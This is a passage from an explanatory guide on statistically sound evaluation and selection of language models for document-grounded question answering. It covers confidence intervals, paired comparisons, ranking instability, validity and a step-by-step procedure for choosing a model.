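This formula works badly for small categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score in ResearchQA was 0.870, apparently 20 right out of 23 questions. The formula gives an interval from 0.73 to 1.01, although no score can exceed 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests and found that such intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

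They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which many statistics programs can calculate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For three of the models in ResearchQA, it gives:

| Model | Right out of 23 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 0.48 | 0.29 to 0.67 |

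A gap of three questions between the first two models could easily be chance. The gap between the first and last is stronger evidence of a real difference, because a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time if the two models were equally good.

Two models may differ in quality even when their scores don't separate them. Under the Bayesian method, a buyer with no prior opinion of either model would conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro has about an 86% chance of being truly better than Claude Opus 4.7 on this score. That is a good enough reason to choose Gemini if the models cost the same and are otherwise equal, but a poor reason to pay twice as much for it.

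Several questions about the same document provide less information than the same number about different documents, because a model that misreads a table may get every question about it wrong. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

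#### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Some questions are hard for both models, and those no longer add noise to the comparison. If b is the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right, then:

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

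Suppose model C gets 160 of 200 questions right and model D gets 150. C's lead is five points, but its margin of error depends on how much their errors overlap:

| Errors | Both right | Only C right | Only D right | Both wrong | 95% interval for C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the same questions | 145 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 0.7 to 9.3 points |
| Unrelated | 120 | 40 | 30 | 10 | −3.2 to 13.2 points |

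C's lead is probably real in the first row but could be chance in the second. The tester can't tell which row applies from two separate accuracy figures, so they have to keep the individual answers.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. For questions marked right or wrong, with one answer from each model, it becomes:

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and d is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a five-point difference, the test needs this many questions:

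| Questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 306 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 35% | 1,091 |

These numbers apply to each category the tester wants to compare separately. With 100 questions in a category and a disagreement rate of 20%, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

Asking each question several times helps a little. If questions are evenly spread from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that averaging four answers to each question halves the variance of a model's score. More repetitions can remove at most two thirds of the variance in that case, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against reducing the randomness of a model's answers just to get steadier scores, since that can change how the model behaves. A company should test a model at the randomness setting it plans to use.

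For a weighted average, the standard error combines those of the categories:

standard error = √(sum of (weight × category's standard error)²)

With 100 questions in each category, A's lead of 0.006 under equal weights has a margin of error of about 0.042, before any gain in precision from comparing the models on the same questions, so it may well be noise. B's lead of 0.098 under the ferry company's weights has a margin of 0.056, so it probably isn't noise. The formula can also be used to decide where to add questions. For the ferry company, uncertainty about multi-hop questions matters most because they carry 40% of the weight.

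#### Many comparisons

Eight models form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and each comparison had a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester would expect one or two "significant" differences. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.18%. The probability of about 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-OSS-120B is above that threshold. The lead is convincing if the tester had planned to compare those two models, but not if the tester picked them as the best and worst of eight after seeing the scores. Comparing the models question by question might still meet the threshold, but it requires the individual answers.

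The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Liu and colleagues used for CRUMQs, detects more real differences with the same protection against false positives. It starts with the comparison least likely to be due to chance and applies the strict threshold of 5%/28. The threshold for the next comparison is 5%/27, then 5%/26, and so on until a comparison fails. Testing all pairs in all five categories would mean 140 comparisons, so it is better to choose the few that matter in advance.

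The highest score also tends to overstate the accuracy of the model that earned it. Suppose eight models would each get 80% right in the long run, and each answers its own set of 100 questions. The best score among them will average about 86%, but the chosen model will still get about 80% right in use. It should therefore answer a fresh set of questions before anyone relies on its score.

### Why overall rankings are unstable

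*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task test to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's theorem, a classic result about elections, implies that no method of combining the tasks' rankings can meet every reasonable requirement. One such requirement is that adding a losing model should not change the order of the others.

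When models are ranked by counting wins, adding other models can reverse the order of two models. Suppose a model gets a point for every rival it beats in each category. B beats A in four categories and A beats B in one, so B leads by 4 to 1, even though two of B's wins are by only 0.01. Then suppose the comparison adds four older models that nobody would buy, which score 0.70 on unanswerable questions and do worse than A and B in every other category. A beats all four in all five categories and rises to 21 points. B beats them in only four categories and rises to 20, so A now leads.

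Zhang and Hardt searched for such reversals in 11 tests that rank models by win rate. In more than half of the tests, adding weaker models could move a leading model up or down the ranking of leaders by at least half its length. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) gives an example in which adding Llama-2, a 2023 model, changes the order of models near the top.

Averaging scores avoids this problem, because A's average doesn't depend on which other models took the test. But averages remain sensitive to weights. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct labels in a task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then looked for the combination that changed the ranking most:

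| Test | Tasks | Disagreement between tasks (0 to 1) | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 similar language tasks | 0.13 | 33% |
| OpenLLM | 6 varied tasks | 0.82 | 86% |

These are worst cases, and some reduce a task's weight almost to zero. But even when every task kept at least half its weight, a model on OpenLLM could move 45% of the way through the ranking.

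Among the seven tests that average scores, those with more disagreement between tasks tended to have less stable rankings. Categories that all rank the models in the same order produce a stable overall ranking but add little information. When categories expose different weaknesses, the overall ranking depends heavily on the weights. A test of this second kind is more useful for choosing a model, provided that it reports the category scores and the buyer supplies the weights.

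### Do the categories measure different abilities?

A precise score is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks.

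One recommendation is to measure only the intended ability. For example, if a multi-hop test requires answers in a strict format, a model may fail because of the format. A tester can check this by asking simple lookup questions in the same format. If the model fails those too, it has a formatting problem, whatever its multi-hop ability.

Several category scores may also reflect one underlying property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applied the standard statistical method for finding the abilities behind test scores to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, and the dominant factor mostly reflected model size. Kearns's proposed method, which accounts for size separately, predicted results on new tests better than an existing method did. If size has the same effect on document-grounded questions, large models will tend to do better in every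 category, and a buyer will learn the same thing from most of the scores.

A tester with results from a dozen or more models can compare the models' rankings across categories. If single-fact and yes/no scores always rise and fall together, one of the two may be enough for choosing a model. Unanswerable questions should probably be scored separately, because strong models differ widely in how readily they abstain. A separate score would reveal the weakness of a model such as B, which scores high in the other categories but 0.55 on unanswerable questions.

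Item response theory, which Carmel and colleagues used to measure the difficulty of questions, can also rank models. It gives more credit for questions that sharply separate strong models from weak ones, so two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates, as *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) explains. The method is useful for comparing models that answered different questions, or for choosing a short set of informative ones. But its simplest versions assume a single ability, which can't explain why A is better at abstaining and worse at multi-hop questions. Accuracy on a representative sample is also closer than an ability estimate to what users will experience.

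### Do the scores predict success in use?

Even well-separated categories may not predict which model will help users most. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, distinguishes two requirements. A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with results that matter outside the test. It also has incremental validity if adding its scores to general ability scores improves the prediction of those results. For the ferry company, a multi-hop score would have incremental validity if using it with the models' overall scores predicted how many answers staff can use better than the overall scores alone.

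*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong test scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases don't show how common failure is, because they aren't a random sample and failures may attract more attention than routine successes. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that statistical tests of whether scores reflect one ability or several can disagree with tests of what those scores predict. So even if a statistical analysis finds that multi-hop questions measure a separate ability, scores on those questions may not help predict success in use.

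None of these studies tested whether category scores on document-grounded questions predict success in use. Until someone does, a company has to rely on its own trial, and published scores may not apply to its use of a model.

#### Different documents and questions

A category's name may not show whether its questions match the intended use. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) notes that a "poetry" test may contain no haikus, and it presents a tool that searches more than 20 collections of tests for questions that match a described use. The ferry company could use such a search to check whether a "multi-hop" test has any questions that lead from a ship to a safety rule. If the test only has questions about film directors' birthplaces, its score is weak evidence of how well a model would answer the company's questions.

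The subject of the documents may matter too. Imran and Solanky found that models did worst on papers about education and machine learning, and better on papers about economics and history. With only 100 questions spread over all the fields, some of this variation must be due to chance.

#### Different search engines and prompts

A published score measures the search engine, the instructions and the model together. Liu and colleagues found that no single combination of search components did best on both of their sets of unanswerable questions. The best setting can also differ between single-fact and summary questions, so a model tested with one search engine may rank differently with another.

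Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured a similar problem in 22 tests of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. They calculated how far a ranking reflects lasting differences between models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = M / (M + Q/n + S/k + R/(nk))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. Q is the variance due to different questions suiting different models, and S is the variance due to different scaffolds suiting different models. R is the remaining noise, n is the number of questions and k is the number of scaffolds. Adding questions shrinks Q/n and R/(nk), but not S/k. If M and S are equal and the test uses one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many questions the test has. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.8.

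Rankings of whole systems had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. For rankings of the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by less than 0.1. These were agent tasks, not document-grounded questions, but search engines and prompts can favour some models over others in the same way. A company that has already chosen its search engine should therefore compare complete systems that use it. This is also easier than finding out which model is best in general.

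#### Leaked questions

A published test and its answers may end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that scores on public tests partly reflect memorised questions and answer options, and recommends unpublished questions with varied wording. In a document-grounded test, asking questions without the document or with an altered version can help reveal memorised answers.

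Private questions can leak too. Before sending them to an outside service, the tester should check whether the provider trains on its customers' inputs.

#### Changes to the model

A provider may update a model without changing its name, and an update that improves multi-hop answers may also make the model less likely to abstain. The company's own changes carry similar risks. For example, a new prompt that tells the model to be more helpful may raise both its summary scores and its false commitment rate. Recording the exact versions of the model, prompt, search index and judge with every result makes it possible to find the cause of a change in scores.

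### What rankings are good for

Despite these problems, a rough ranking is an easy way to drop weak candidates, because it takes few questions to detect a large difference. If one model is 30 points better than another and they disagree on 40% of questions, the planning formula gives 27 questions.

Published scores can help before a company runs its own test, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 tests and uses a model's known scores to predict the missing ones. A model that does badly on most published reading tests is therefore unlikely to be the best choice for the ferry company.

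A small selection of tasks can also rank systems much as a full test does. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), rankings of 16 systems on a few tasks from each test had correlations between 0.75 and 0.99 with the full test's rankings. But the selection used the results of the full tests, so the same tasks may rank new systems less accurately. A correlation of 0.75 is good enough for removing the bottom half of a list but too low for choosing between two finalists.

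The screening should cover abstention as well as accuracy. Otherwise, a company that faces costly errors may reject a cautious model that suits it before considering those costs. Slow responses can also be a reason to drop a candidate. In ResearchQA, average response times ranged from 2.9 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B to 30.4 seconds for Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-4.7 took 5.6 seconds and had higher citation accuracy than either.

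### A decision procedure

1. **Set minimum scores for critical categories before seeing any results.** Suppose the ferry company requires at least 0.80 on unanswerable questions and 0.75 on multi-hop ones. A fails the second requirement and B fails the first. The company should then look for a third model or improve the system, for example by adding a check that the retrieved text is sufficient. It shouldn't let a good average hide the failure. To be safe, the lower end of the 95% interval should meet the minimum. A score of 0.90 on 100 questions has a lower end of 0.83 and passes, while 20 out of 23 has a lower end of 0.68 and does not.

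2. **Screen the candidates.** Published results and about 30 questions per category are enough to remove the clearly weak ones. Close calls should stay in, because a small test can't settle them.

3. **Take the weights from logged questions.** Two people label a random sample by category, with the documents at hand. Logs have a bias of their own, since staff stop asking questions that the old system handled badly. Asking a few of them what they no longer bother to ask can reveal missing categories.

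4. **Estimate what errors cost.** The people who deal with the consequences should say how many needless abstentions they would accept to avoid one false commitment. They don't need an exact number. If the break-even cost is 6.6 and everyone's estimate is between 10 and 50, the choice is clear. If the estimates fall on both sides, it may help to treat topics differently, with stricter rules for safety inspections than for passenger numbers.

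5. **Test the finalists on the same new questions.** Each finalist should use the company's own search engine, prompt and settings. The tester compares the answers question by question, using the weights and costs from the previous steps. If the remaining difference is within the margin of error, price and speed can decide.

6. **Run a trial with real questions and the company's own documents.** *Optimizing Retrieval Components for a Shared Backbone via Component-Wise Multi-Stage Training* (2026) describes such a trial for legal search systems, with 389 real user queries. The judges didn't know which system had produced which answer, and the order of the answers was random. They preferred the new system 173 times and the old one 144 times, with 72 ties. Without the ties, the new system won 54.6% of the comparisons, but the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 60%, so the two could be equally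 good. The team treated the trial as a final check after earlier tests had favoured the new system, which added only a tenth of a second per query. A trial of this size can catch a serious problem, but it can't prove a small improvement.

7. **Retest after every change to the model, prompt, search engine or documents.** Rerunning the same questions allows a precise comparison with the old answers. A second set, which nobody uses for tuning, shows whether improvements extend beyond familiar questions. When documents change, somebody must also check the answer key, because a new annual report can make an unanswerable question answerable. If a critical category falls below its minimum, the company should go back to the previous version until it finds the cause. If the provider no longer offers that version, the runner-up from step 5 is the natural replacement, after a retest of its own.
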